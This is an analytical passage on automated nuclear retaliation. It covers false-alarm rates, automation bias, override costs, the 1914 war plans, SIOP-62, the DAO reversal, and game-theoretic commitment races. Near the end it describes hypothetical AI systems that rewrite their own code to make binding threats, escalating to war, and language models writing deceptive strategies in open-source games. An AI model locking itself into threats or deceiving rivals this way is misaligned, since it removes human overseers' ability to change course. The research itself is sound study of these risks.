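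The calculation also assumes that the machine deters every attack. Suppose it deters nine out of ten, leaving a 1% yearly chance of an attack. The machine's response to that attack is nuclear war, so the defender's expected loss is 1 a year, twice what it was without the machine, even with no accidents. The 0.5% limit therefore has to cover every launch, including those that follow a real attack.

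These figures count only the defender's losses. If the defender gave equal weight to the destruction of the country it hit by mistake, the limit in the first row would fall to 0.25%.

### Why nobody knows the error rate

A government deciding whether to build the machine would want to know whether *p* was nearer 0.05% or 5%, but it couldn't learn this from operating experience in time. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5% a year, it would need to run the system for about 600 years without a mistaken launch.

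The record of warning systems gives a rough idea of how reliable such a machine would have to be. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, none of them caused by an attack. One followed a real Soviet training launch, another followed a piece of falling rocket, and the other two were the simulation and the chip. A machine that faced two such alarms a year could fire at no more than one in 400 of them without exceeding a 0.5% annual risk of firing by mistake. Over eighteen months, there were also 147 lower-level conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 3,703 routine ones.

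Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the system would also miss more real launches. A machine's false alarm rate therefore means little without its rate of missed attacks, and there is almost no data on missed attacks. Designers have to use simulated attacks to both train and test a model, so good test results show only that it can handle situations its designers imagined. For example, a designer who forgot the Moon when writing the rules would probably have left it out of the simulation too.

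Lin also argues that people can recognise a bad output only if they can compare it with a known truth. They can make that comparison when a model predicts which aircraft part will fail next, but not when its output is a judgement about what an enemy intends.

Tests also leave out much of what a crisis would involve. Borning wrote in 1987 that, as far as outsiders knew, neither superpower had tested its command system with both sides on high alert at once. Each side's precautions could then appear on the other's sensors as preparations for attack. Unrelated events may also coincide. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president,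 the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on exercise. Software that merges reports into a single picture could combine four such mistakes into convincing evidence of an attack.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on when it comes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm a century. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, only about 9% of its alarms will be real. In a crisis where the yearly chance is one in ten, about 91% will be. An officer who dismisses an alarm in a quiet year and believes the same alarm in a crisis is reasoning correctly, but may still start a war because of a faulty chip. A fixed launch threshold doesn't adjust to the political situation unless somebody adds a way to adjust it and judges the situation correctly.

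Some people would also try to make the system fail. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that making models resist deceptive inputs has proved very hard. An attacker might try to hide a real strike, while a third party might fake one. A low error rate in random tests is weak evidence that the system would withstand these attacks, because an adversary looks for an input that causes a failure. Hackers could also alter the software after the tests.

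Finding and fixing the causes of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 cost over $16 million, but GAO reported in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

### When the human check is only nominal

Putting a person between the alarm and the launch helps to the extent that the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's. If a machine gives one false alarm every ten years and an officer wrongly accepts one in twenty false alarms, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.5% a year. If the officer has only the machine's report to go on and accepts half of the false alarms, the chance rises to 5% a year.

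Automation bias makes the second situation more likely. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say that this bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. They study it through accidents involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences.

The experimental evidence is less one-sided. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) contrast research on automation bias with research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with help from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the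 most knowledgeable. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the helper as highly competent.

If the same pattern holds among officials, those with only brief training in AI might be the worst people to put in charge of an AI warning system. But the participants were members of the public, and their answers had no real consequences. The officers of 1980 were quick to distrust their system, which they knew well and had seen fail before. An officer whose system has been right for twenty years has less reason to doubt it and less practice at doing so.

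A human check can also fail because of the rules around it. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on *any* indication of an attack, so although a human was in the loop, he had nothing to judge. SAC then told him that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's message with data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the force, which gave him a second source for judging the warning.

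Lin points out that the usual promise of human control would be met even if every step were automated, from the satellites to a confident recommendation on the leader's desk. NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation, reports a similar concern among its advisers that a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough if new technology makes the information unreliable.

### The mistakes people make

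No AI was involved when people misread the swans in 1956. Brzezinski, alone in the middle of the night, was ready to recommend nuclear retaliation for an attack that did not exist. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner even though their human chain of command was fully functioning.

False alarms also teach people to distrust warnings. Brown worried that repeated errors would cause officers to ignore a real warning, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped with an attack that began with a burst of stray data. For deterrence, an officer who dismisses a real attack fails as badly as a machine that reports a false one, though the two mistakes have very different consequences.

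People may also act without authority, which a machine has no motive to do. Lin suggests using AI to help prevent this. The Pentagon continuously reviews everyone who works with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as money troubles, alcohol misuse or security violations, and AI could flag cases for a person to examine. It could also help confirm people's identities, for instance by the way they walk, before they are allowed near a weapon. People would usually have time to correct a mistake in either task.

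Better warning could reduce false alarms too. Lin thinks AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster, leaving leaders more of their few minutes to think, though he adds that it might produce false indications of its own. In June 1980 NORAD's message conflicted with the sensors, and a simple program could have detected this in the first second, before the bomber crews were out of bed. If the program could only cast doubt on alarms and never raise or act on one, its errors could not start a war, although they could delay the response to a real attack. The program would also have a drawback for a state that wants its threats to look automatic, because it would give leaders another reason to hold fire.

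## Decisions frozen in advance, and the value of being able to change course

An automated launch system can start a needless war even if all its sensors work. Suppose the rule is "Launch if three nuclear explosions occur on our territory within an hour", and a rebel general in the enemy's army fires three missiles without permission. The enemy's government arrests him and phones to apologise. The people who wrote the rule were thinking of an attack ordered by the enemy's government, so the system counts the explosions correctly, applies the rule correctly, and attacks a country whose government was trying to prevent a war.

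They could add an exception for unauthorised attacks, but then somebody would have to decide whether an attack was unauthorised, and an enemy who had attacked on purpose could blame a rebel general. There would also be cases nobody had thought of. The economists Halac and Yared observe that constitutional rules on government budgets can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so some discretion may be best.

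### Three ways to lose the chance to change course

The clearest example of a frozen decision is a launch rule in a machine with no override, because nobody can revise it once an attack has begun. In other cases, someone has the authority to revise the decision but not the time. A president with six minutes may legally order almost anything, but in practice will pick a prepared option from the briefcase or do nothing. An army may have both the authority and several days, and still be unable to change course because its staff has drawn up only one set of railway timetables.

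These problems need different remedies. An override does little good when a machine fires within seconds, and an extra hour is little use to a general who needs months to write a new plan.

They also differ in how well they make a threat believable. Only the missing override reliably binds a leader to retaliate. A shortage of time favours the default outcome, which is a launch if a machine is armed but no launch if the missiles need an order. The lack of an alternative plan limits how a state can attack but does not oblige it to.

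### Rules with a way out

A government that wants low inflation can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Average inflation falls, but the banker does too little to help when the economy slumps. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Susanne Lohmann (1992) showed how an escape clause could help. The government keeps the right to dismiss the banker, but doing so costs it an amount *c*. It therefore dismisses the banker only if

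(loss under the banker's policy) − (loss under its own policy) > *c*.

In ordinary times the difference is small, so the banker can ignore the government. In an extreme slump the difference would exceed *c*, so the banker changes policy to avoid dismissal. Lohmann proved that a government that can choose both the banker and the cost does better this way than with a banker it can never overrule.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked more generally how many options people should take away from their later selves. Their model describes someone who will be tempted to spend too much next year but will also learn how badly she needs the money. Her need will be either low (θ*l*) or high (θ*h*), and only she will know which. When the time comes, she will give the future only a fraction β of the weight she thinks it deserves now. Amador and his co-authors proved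 that she should remove the choice entirely if

β ≤ θ*l*/θ*h*.

If spending is twice as valuable in an emergency as in an ordinary year, the right-hand side is one half. A person who will later give the future less than half its proper weight will want to spend more in an ordinary year than she would now approve for an emergency, so she should fix her spending in advance. Someone who will give the future 80% of its proper weight should leave herself some choice.

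When the need to spend can take many levels, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. This minimum rules out spending that no real need could justify, along with some borderline cases, and under fairly mild conditions no other restriction is needed. A loose military counterpart would be a law that required a leader to retaliate but let her choose the targets and timing.

The trade-off exists only because nobody else can check how much the person needs the money. If an outsider could verify the need, she could sign a contract that released extra money only in real emergencies. A launch rule that waits for explosions on home territory is an attempt at such a contract, since explosions are easier to verify than radar tracks. But sensors can't show whether the enemy's government ordered the attack.

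### What an override would have to cost

Suppose a retaliation machine has an override, but its owner loses *c* by using it. The owner might face a legal penalty or lose something valuable. The other numbers are the same invented ones used in the attack game.

After a real attack, the owner loses 5 if she yields and 100 if she retaliates. Using the override adds a penalty of *c*, so she will use it to yield if 5 + *c* is less than 100, and the machine binds her only if *c* is above 95. After an alarm she knows is false, she loses 100 if the machine launches and only *c* if she stops it, so she will stop it if *c* is below 100. Only a penalty between 95 and 100 both binds her after a real attack and lets her stop a mistaken launch.

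But she may not know whether the alarm is false. Let *q* be her estimate of the chance that it is. Launching costs 100 in either case, while stopping costs *c* plus, on average, 5(1 − *q*) for yielding to an attack that may be real. She therefore stops the launch if

*q* > (*c* − 95)/5.

| Cost of the override | After an attack she knows is real | How likely a false alarm must seem before she stops the launch |
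|---|---|---|
| 50 | She stops the launch | She always stops it |
| 96 | The machine launches | More than 20% |
| 99 | The machine launches | More than 80% |
| 120 | The machine launches | She never stops it |

If the penalty for overriding the machine is 96, an attacker could get the owner to override it by making a false alarm seem more than 20% likely, perhaps by striking just after a series of computer faults. If the penalty is 99, an owner who is 75% sure that the alarm is false will still let the machine start a nuclear war.

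Even within the range, the override has little value, because accepting a penalty of 96 to avoid a loss of 100 saves only 4. The override would save the country more if the penalty fell on the leader alone. But she would have to dread that penalty almost as much as the destruction of her country, and nobody could set it that precisely.

Lohmann's government has an easier task because the harm from ignoring a severe slump is much greater than the temptation to interfere in an ordinary year, which leaves many values of *c* between them. In the attack game, stopping the machine is worth 95 to its owner after a real attack and 100 after a false alarm, so *c* must fall within a gap of 5, the amount she would lose by yielding. If the attack destroyed most of the country, so that she would lose 95 by yielding, any *c* between 5 and 100 would deter her from stopping the machine after a real attack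 but not after a false alarm. The compromise therefore works for the widest range of *c* in an all-out attack, when the leader least needs to be bound.

An owner also can't simply choose *c*. In a later article, Lohmann argues that the political cost of overriding an institution is neither zero nor infinite and depends on how its audiences would react. Voters who would forgive a leader for stopping a launch after a false alarm might also forgive her for stopping one after a real attack.

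### The timetables of July 1914

The First World War is the best-known example of a war that military plans supposedly forced on political leaders. The historian A. J. P. Taylor called it "war by timetable". In July 1914 Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia over the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Russia supported Serbia, and Germany supported Austria-Hungary. Germany's Schlieffen Plan depended on mobilising faster than Russia, so that most of the German army could defeat France before the Russians were ready in the east. The Germans therefore thought they couldn't wait while Russia prepared.

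On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly hoped that France would stay out, and asked to send the whole army against Russia instead. By his own account, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The Kaiser had the authority to change the plan, but his staff had no other plan ready.

In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg objects that this kind of story excuses the politicians. He accepts most of one argument for it, that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short negotiations that might have succeeded. But Russia's earlier mobilisation of part of its army against Austria had made the Germans willing to negotiate. Until they learned of it, they had thought the Russians were bluffing. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, then changed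 his mind, and at three on the morning of 30 July he demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution.

Trachtenberg also thinks the Russians knew what they were risking. On 24 and 25 July they had begun preparing to mobilise, and they tried to keep this secret to get as far as possible before Germany responded. If they had thought the preparations were harmless, they could have made them openly.

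Other historians describe choices that the timetable story leaves out. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, presents Bethmann's support for Austria as a "calculated risk". Hoping to split Germany's opponents, Bethmann backed a local war against Serbia and accepted that it might become a continental one. The plans were also less fixed than their reputation suggests. *War Planning*, a book on the plans of 1914, describes anxious, poorly informed people who constantly revised them, reversed decisions at the last minute and sometimes improvised major changes.

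Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the same forum, argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any negotiated settlement. If he is right, more time or a better plan might have made little difference, because German leaders wouldn't have used either to avoid war. On Trachtenberg's account, the plans did matter, but mainly in the last few days, after leaders on both sides had knowingly taken large risks.

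### A nuclear war plan with few choices

The first comprehensive American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), came into effect in April 1961. It combined the nuclear forces of the air force, navy and army in one planned attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The historian David Rosenberg called it "an American Schlieffen Plan" (quoted in Burr 2004, *The Creation of SIOP-62*).

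The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, explained the plan to President Kennedy that September in *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962* (1961). The plan had fourteen options, which differed mainly in how long the forces had had to prepare. Option 1 used the 1,685 weapons on bombers and missiles already on alert, while Option 14 assumed at least fourteen hours of preparation and used 3,267. The president could spare most targets in the Soviet Union's satellite states. In principle, he could also order commanders to avoid a whole category of targets, such as cities. But the Joint Chiefs warned that this would involve "grave risks", because "the plan is designed for execution as a whole", and said there was no effective way to rework it quickly after the order to attack.

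Burr retells the writer Fred Kaplan's account of General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asking whether the United States could leave out the Chinese targets if China wasn't fighting. General Thomas Power, who was in charge of the war plan, said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that a plan that killed millions of Chinese when it wasn't even their war was not a good plan. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) includes an estimate that American war plans would kill 104 million Chinese. Crews could have killed millions of people in a country that wasn't fighting by carrying out the plan as written, without any sensor or computer failing.

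The planners had reasons for making the plan so rigid. Later bombers relied on earlier weapons to destroy the air defences in their path, so leaving out some targets could endanger the aircraft sent to others. Weapons a president held back might not survive. Planners also expected an attack to wreck communications, and thought too many options would cause confusion. In 1959 General Nathan Twining, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had called for strikes "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible", with little need for communication once the war had begun. By "automatic" he meant that people would follow a plan without further instructions. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, objected that a single preconceived plan would give up the flexibility of letting several commanders run their own strikes.

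None of these reasons concerned whether an enemy would believe the threat, and a plan like this could make the commitment problem worse. The plan fixed the contents of an attack but left the president free not to order it. Suppose the defender in the attack game also had a limited reply that would make it lose 4 and the attacker lose 10. The defender would prefer this reply to losing 5 by yielding, so the attacker, who stood to gain only 5, would not attack, even without a machine to guarantee the reply. Flexibility can therefore make a threat more believable when it adds an option that the leader would be willing to use.

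The Joint Chiefs also doubted that the Soviets could tell an attack on military targets from an all-out one, because so many of those targets were near cities and the fallout would spread. If the enemy responded to a limited strike as though it were all-out, the defender's loss would again be 100. This is a serious objection to a limited strike with hundreds of weapons, but a weaker one to a strike with two or three.

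President Eisenhower said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but it still took effect. It also appalled Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, but the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) reports that the first plan revised under him was still massively destructive. An insider called its options "five choices for massive retaliation". Burr says the structure of the options did not fundamentally change until the late 1970s. Presidents had the authority to demand alternatives throughout those almost two decades, but planners who regarded flexibility as a weakness still had to draw them up.

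### Why Cold War strategists preferred rules

Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston and colleagues (2013), in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, place this attitude in a wider history. They argue that many American thinkers after 1945 came to see rationality as following explicit rules, ideally ones so complete that anyone, or a computer, could apply them and get the same answer. An older idea of reason included judgement, such as recognising when a rule doesn't fit the case. The strategists and social scientists in the book distrusted judgement partly because the stakes were high. They feared that a frightened or exhausted leader would make a fatal mistake, and hoped that a method worked out calmly beforehand would be safer.

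This fear was reasonable. Brzezinski nearly recommended nuclear retaliation after a false alarm woke him. But a rule worked out calmly can also be wrong. SIOP-62, for example, came from months of careful staff work.

Strategic Air Command won control of the planning partly by claiming that its computers made it the natural choice. But according to Burr, a navy investigation in October 1960 found that the command used computers for less than 5% of the targeting work. Staff did most of the rest by hand. People had also chosen the assumptions that went into the computers, including that every weapon would explode at ground level, which would produce large amounts of fallout.

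Strategists who preferred rules didn't always prefer automatic retaliation. Herman Kahn was strongly committed to calculation but rejected his own Doomsday Machine, and Schelling used mathematical models to argue for leaving something to chance.

### How people reversed code that was supposed to be permanent

Later engineers tried to make agreements that no one could change. Ethereum is a network of computers that keep copies of a shared ledger and run programs stored on it. In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of Ethereum's currency, ether, into The DAO, a fund that had no managers and ran on such a program. Under the fund's terms, the code took priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

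The program paid out an investor's withdrawal before updating the investor's balance, so a second request could arrive while the balance still looked full. On 17 June somebody used this flaw to withdraw money repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million at the time. The network had run the program exactly as written, and some people argued on that basis that the money now belonged to whoever had taken it.

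Another rule in the code happened to keep the money locked for several weeks. The network's users argued about what to do, and on 20 July most of them adopted new software that moved the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused on principle and kept the old ledger running, without reversing the theft, under the name Ethereum Classic.

No single person could have changed the ledger, but it was permanent only as long as most of the people running the software wanted it to be. When they overrode the code, the network split and they lost some of their reputation for never changing the record. This fits Lohmann's view that an institution can be overridden, but not without some loss.

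A retaliation machine would also depend on people to supply its power, replace its parts and guard its cables. A government that controls those people can shut it down in peacetime, whatever its designers intended. Fewer people would have to agree than on Ethereum, because a launch system belongs to one government. An adversary judging whether the machine is irreversible therefore has to assess the government as well as the code.

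This kind of reversal offers little protection against a mistaken launch. Ethereum's users took 33 days to agree on theirs, and the money was still there to give back. In peacetime, a state could dismantle its automated launch system in that time, which makes its commitment less convincing. Once missiles were on their way, however, it would have half an hour at most to stop them, and usually no means of doing so.

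## When both sides bind themselves

So far only one side has been able to bind itself. If both rivals can, each may commit to standing firm before it learns that the other has done the same.

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Two states that claim the same province are in a similar position. The table lists A's result first and uses the same invented numbers as the attack game.

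| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| A stands firm | 5, −5 | −100, −100 |

Assume that when both states are free to choose, both give way and each gets a payoff of 0. This assumption is optimistic, because a state would do better to stand firm if it were sure its rival would give way. Before the crisis, each state can install a device that forces it to stand firm, but it can't see whether the other has installed one. The devices become visible when the crisis starts, so a state without one gives way to a state with one.

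Let *p* be the chance that B has installed the device. A's average result is then

with the device: 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*

without it: 0(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = −5*p*.

These are equal when 5 = 100*p*, so *p* is 5%. If *p* were lower, A would always install the device, and if it were higher, A never would. In the only equilibrium where both states behave alike, each therefore installs the device 5% of the time. Governments don't make such decisions at random, but the 5% can also stand for how unsure each is about the other.

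Both states have the device in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of crises, and those crises end in disaster. Over twenty independent crises, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5%. Each state averages −0.25 per crisis, which is worse than the 0 it would average if the devices didn't exist.

If a state loses as much by giving way as it gains by prevailing, the chance that each state binds itself is that gain divided by the loss from disaster.

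| Gain from prevailing | Loss if both stand firm | Chance that each binds itself | Chance of disaster in one crisis | Chance of disaster over twenty crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 20 | 100 | 20% | 4% | 56% |
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 6.25% | 72% |

The prospect of a worse disaster makes both sides more cautious, which is the usual argument for nuclear deterrence. But this caution depends on each side accurately estimating the chance that the other has the device. If A thought there was a 3% chance that B had the device when the true figure was 5%, A would install its own every time, and the chance of disaster in a single crisis would be 5%.

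### Why negotiators who bind themselves can fail to agree

Economists have mostly studied this problem in negotiations over money, where failing to agree leaves both sides with nothing. Schelling had argued informally that two bargainers who both try to commit themselves risk a deadlock. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta 2011) describes how Vincent Crawford turned this into a formal model in 1982. In the model, two bargainers choose at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. If their demands are incompatible, each learns its own penalty for backing down but not the other's. Each then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer.

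In a simple version that Dutta uses, a bargainer who backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole sum at stake. Suppose that sum is €100 and each bargainer has a 20% chance of facing the larger loss. B demands €50. A could also demand €50 and be sure of getting it, but might demand €60 instead.

| Who can afford to back down | Chance | What A gets after demanding €60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | €55 |
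| Only B | 16% | €60 |
| Only A | 16% | €50 |
| Neither | 4% | €0 |

When both back down, each accepts the other's offer and they share what is left over. A averages €52.80 with the bolder demand, so an even split isn't stable. In one equilibrium, both demand €60, fail to agree 4% of the time, and average €48 each.

Dutta proves that if the chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium of this version carries some risk of failure. Crawford similarly found that bargainers can usually reach an equilibrium without failures when commitments are likely to hold, because an excessive demand is too dangerous. But if they are unlikely to hold, each side is tempted to ask for a little more and hope that the other can back down, so a weak commitment device can cause failures that a strong one would have prevented.

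In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion. In their model, a bargainer who attempts a commitment is forced either to stick to it or to back down, with fixed odds, and both bargainers try to commit themselves to taking everything. To see why in a simplified example, suppose €100 is at stake, attempts succeed half the time, and two uncommitted bargainers split the money evenly.

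| | The other doesn't try | The other tries |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of not trying | €50 | €25 |
| Average result of trying | €75 | €37.50 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try, and a quarter of the time both succeed and get nothing. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, such a clash may be unavoidable when bargainers can attempt commitments only before talks begin and can't be certain of success.

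Perfectly reliable commitments do not remove the problem. An earlier paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), considers irrevocable commitments with a small cost. In its model, either one side gets everything or, in the only equilibrium that treats both alike, they probably fail to agree. In the simplified example, if committing cost €1 and always worked, each side would commit 98% of the time and the talks would fail 96% of the time.

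These figures don't carry over directly to nuclear crises. A bargainer whose opponent has committed to taking everything has nothing more to lose from a deadlock, whereas in the game of chicken a deadlock is twenty times worse than giving way. If the device in that game worked only half the time, each state would try to install it in 10% of crises instead of 5%, and the chance of disaster would still be 0.25%. Both states would always try to install it only if it worked less than 5% of the time. Mutual commitment is therefore most tempting when giving way seems nearly as bad as war, as it might to a government that expected to be overthrown for backing down.

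Dutta also doubts that failure is as common as the models suggest. A ruinous penalty could force a person to stick to a demand, but it is hard to see why anything would force her to back down whatever the other side does. The models' prediction also depends on treating the cost of backing down as all-or-nothing. If backing down can cost any amount, a greedier demand leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding and so makes the opponent more likely to hold out, which discourages greedy demands. When both bargainers face the same uncertain cost and then observe it almost exactly, Dutta finds that disagreement disappears from the equilibrium.

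### What people did with the power to commit

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment with 288 students in Jena that found far less conflict than these theories might suggest. Pairs of students divided €12. One student proposed a division and the other set the lowest share she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In some sessions the responder could announce an irrevocable minimum beforehand, and in others both students could do so at the same time. Everyone played sixteen rounds, each with a different partner.

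When only the responder could commit, standard theory predicted that she would demand €10, but most responders asked for about half. When both could commit, almost everyone eventually demanded €5 or €6, and deadlocks nearly vanished. By the last round, agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in sessions where nobody could commit. Chlaß and Miettinen think the students cared about returning fair treatment and about both sides having similar freedom to choose.

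This is good evidence that the power to commit need not cause conflict, but the students had two advantages over nuclear rivals. First, they could all see what an even split of €12 was, while two governments may disagree about how to divide a province fairly, or whether to divide it at all. Second, the students had sixteen attempts and an early deadlock cost them only a few euros, so they could learn from it, and agreement became more common as they did.

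Time can also help real negotiators. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, modelled commitments that wear off at random. The two sides start with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment wears off. The terms are more equal if commitments wear off quickly. A strike or a trade dispute can end this way, but two launch systems that fire within minutes leave no time for either commitment to wear off.

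### The race to commit first

Chicken also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one state binds itself and the other gives way. The order of moves can determine which one occurs. If A installs its device first and B sees it, B must choose between −5 and −100, so B gives way and A gains 5. Each state would therefore like to install its device first.

This weakens the claim that when one state automates, its rivals have reason to do the same. Once A has visibly and irreversibly bound itself to stand firm, B would be foolish to copy it. B has the strongest reason to bind itself before A does, or when it doubts that A's device is real. At least in this game, then, a state has more reason to automate when it expects a rival to do so than when the rival already has.

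In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) generalised this concern to future AI systems that could bind themselves by rewriting their own code. The essay is about agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a threat arose. They threaten others when they think it will work, and give in to threats that are credible enough. Each wants to commit before learning what the others have committed to, because anything it learns may pressure it into giving way. Being first therefore depends on whether the other agent knows about a commitment when it chooses its own, not on which commitment was made earlier.

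All the agents would gain if they thought longer before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it understands least. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that both decide to punish bullying severely. One counts it as bullying to demand more than a certain standard formula for fair division would give, and the other uses a different formula. Years later they meet, each regards the other's reasonable request as an attack, and their commitments lead to all-out war. Kokotajlo describes the claims as weakly held and isn't certain that the problem is big.

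One objection is that a sensible agent would refuse to reward commitments designed to exploit it. Suppose two people have to divide €10, and one commits herself to taking €6 or nothing. The other could accept with a probability slightly below five in six. Her demand would then bring her slightly less than €5 on average, so she might as well have asked for half. In the game of chicken, B could adopt a policy of standing firm 5% of the time against any rival that bound itself. A would then gain nothing by binding itself, because its expected payoff would be 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25.

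This works if A learns about the policy before it installs its device. If A has already installed it, B loses an average of 9.75 by following the policy but would lose only 5 by giving way, so it has the usual reason not to follow through. The refusal is itself a commitment, and B has to make it early and convince A of it, so there is still a race. Two agents that both refuse to be exploited can also end up fighting if they disagree about what counts as exploitation, as Kokotajlo's two AI systems do. Still, B loses much less on average under this policy than it would by resisting every time, and many people do resist unfair demands even when it leaves them worse off.

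Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that people may hand decisions to AI systems to make their commitments credible. If others make incompatible commitments, this may lead to a race or a conflict. Hammond and colleagues suggest researching systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. The ability to renegotiate would make a clash less likely but, like an override, would weaken a threat.

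Rivals could also agree to announce any commitment a month before it takes effect. Each side would then have time to cancel its own commitment after seeing the other's. They would still have to trust each other not to have a secret commitment already in force.

### Programs that cooperate by reading each other

Commitments can also help two sides cooperate, if each can make its own behaviour depend on the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who choose once and independently both defect and get 1 each.

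In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other before acting. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) formalizes each program as a function that takes the opponent's source code as input and returns an action, possibly chosen at random.

The simplest cooperative program has one rule: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." If both players submit it, each program finds that the texts match and cooperates, so both players get 3. If B submits any other program, such as one that always defects, A's program finds a difference and defects, so B gets at most 1. The same is true for A, so neither player gains by changing. They cooperate even though they play only once and can't punish a cheat in later rounds.

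The rule is fragile because it depends on the exact text. If B's programmer adds a space or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though both players wanted to cooperate. Two players who hadn't agreed on the exact text beforehand would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

Later researchers designed programs that predict each other's behaviour instead of comparing texts. One of them, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though it seems circular for each to need a proof about the other. If a formal system can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true", the theorem guarantees that the system can also prove S.

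If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find the proof it needs and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional claim, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof and cooperates. The two programs can be written quite differently, as long as their logic supports the proof, but searching for proofs may take an impractical amount of computing.

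In 2018, Caspar Oesterheld published a repair that uses simulation instead of proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulations cooperates outright, and each program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both always cooperate. This takes an average of twenty program runs. A program that always defects would exploit the 5% and average 1.15, far below the 3 that each program gets when both cooperate.

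None of these repairs determines which agreement the players reach. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* describes a folk theorem, a general result that programs like these can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Many of those outcomes are lopsided. For example, one player could submit a program that cooperates only with opponents that let it defect a quarter of the time, and an opponent that read this program might do best to comply. Players then race to commit first again, this time by submitting the program that others have to adapt to.

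Language models can also read programs, and they can often recognize when two differently written programs do the same thing. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of other players' strategies to get around the practical difficulties of exact program equilibrium. But a language model can misread a strategy, so the players lose the guarantee that a proof would give them.

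Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict and classify the strategies in such programs, and had models write programs of their own. They studied pairs of models and larger populations in which successful strategies could spread. The resulting strategies included cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner consider these games a workable setting for studying cooperation between AI systems and steering them towards it. The deceptive strategies suggest that letting a rival read the code isn't enough to create trust, because the programmer can write it to mislead the rival.

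### What nuclear rivals would need

Conditional programs could remove the danger from the original game of chicken. Suppose each state installs a device with the rule "Give way if the other side's device has this same rule, and otherwise stand firm." Two such devices give way to each other, and both states get 0. A state that instead installed a device that always stands firm would get −100. The conditional devices bind their owners as firmly as unconditional ones, but neither state can gain by demanding more.

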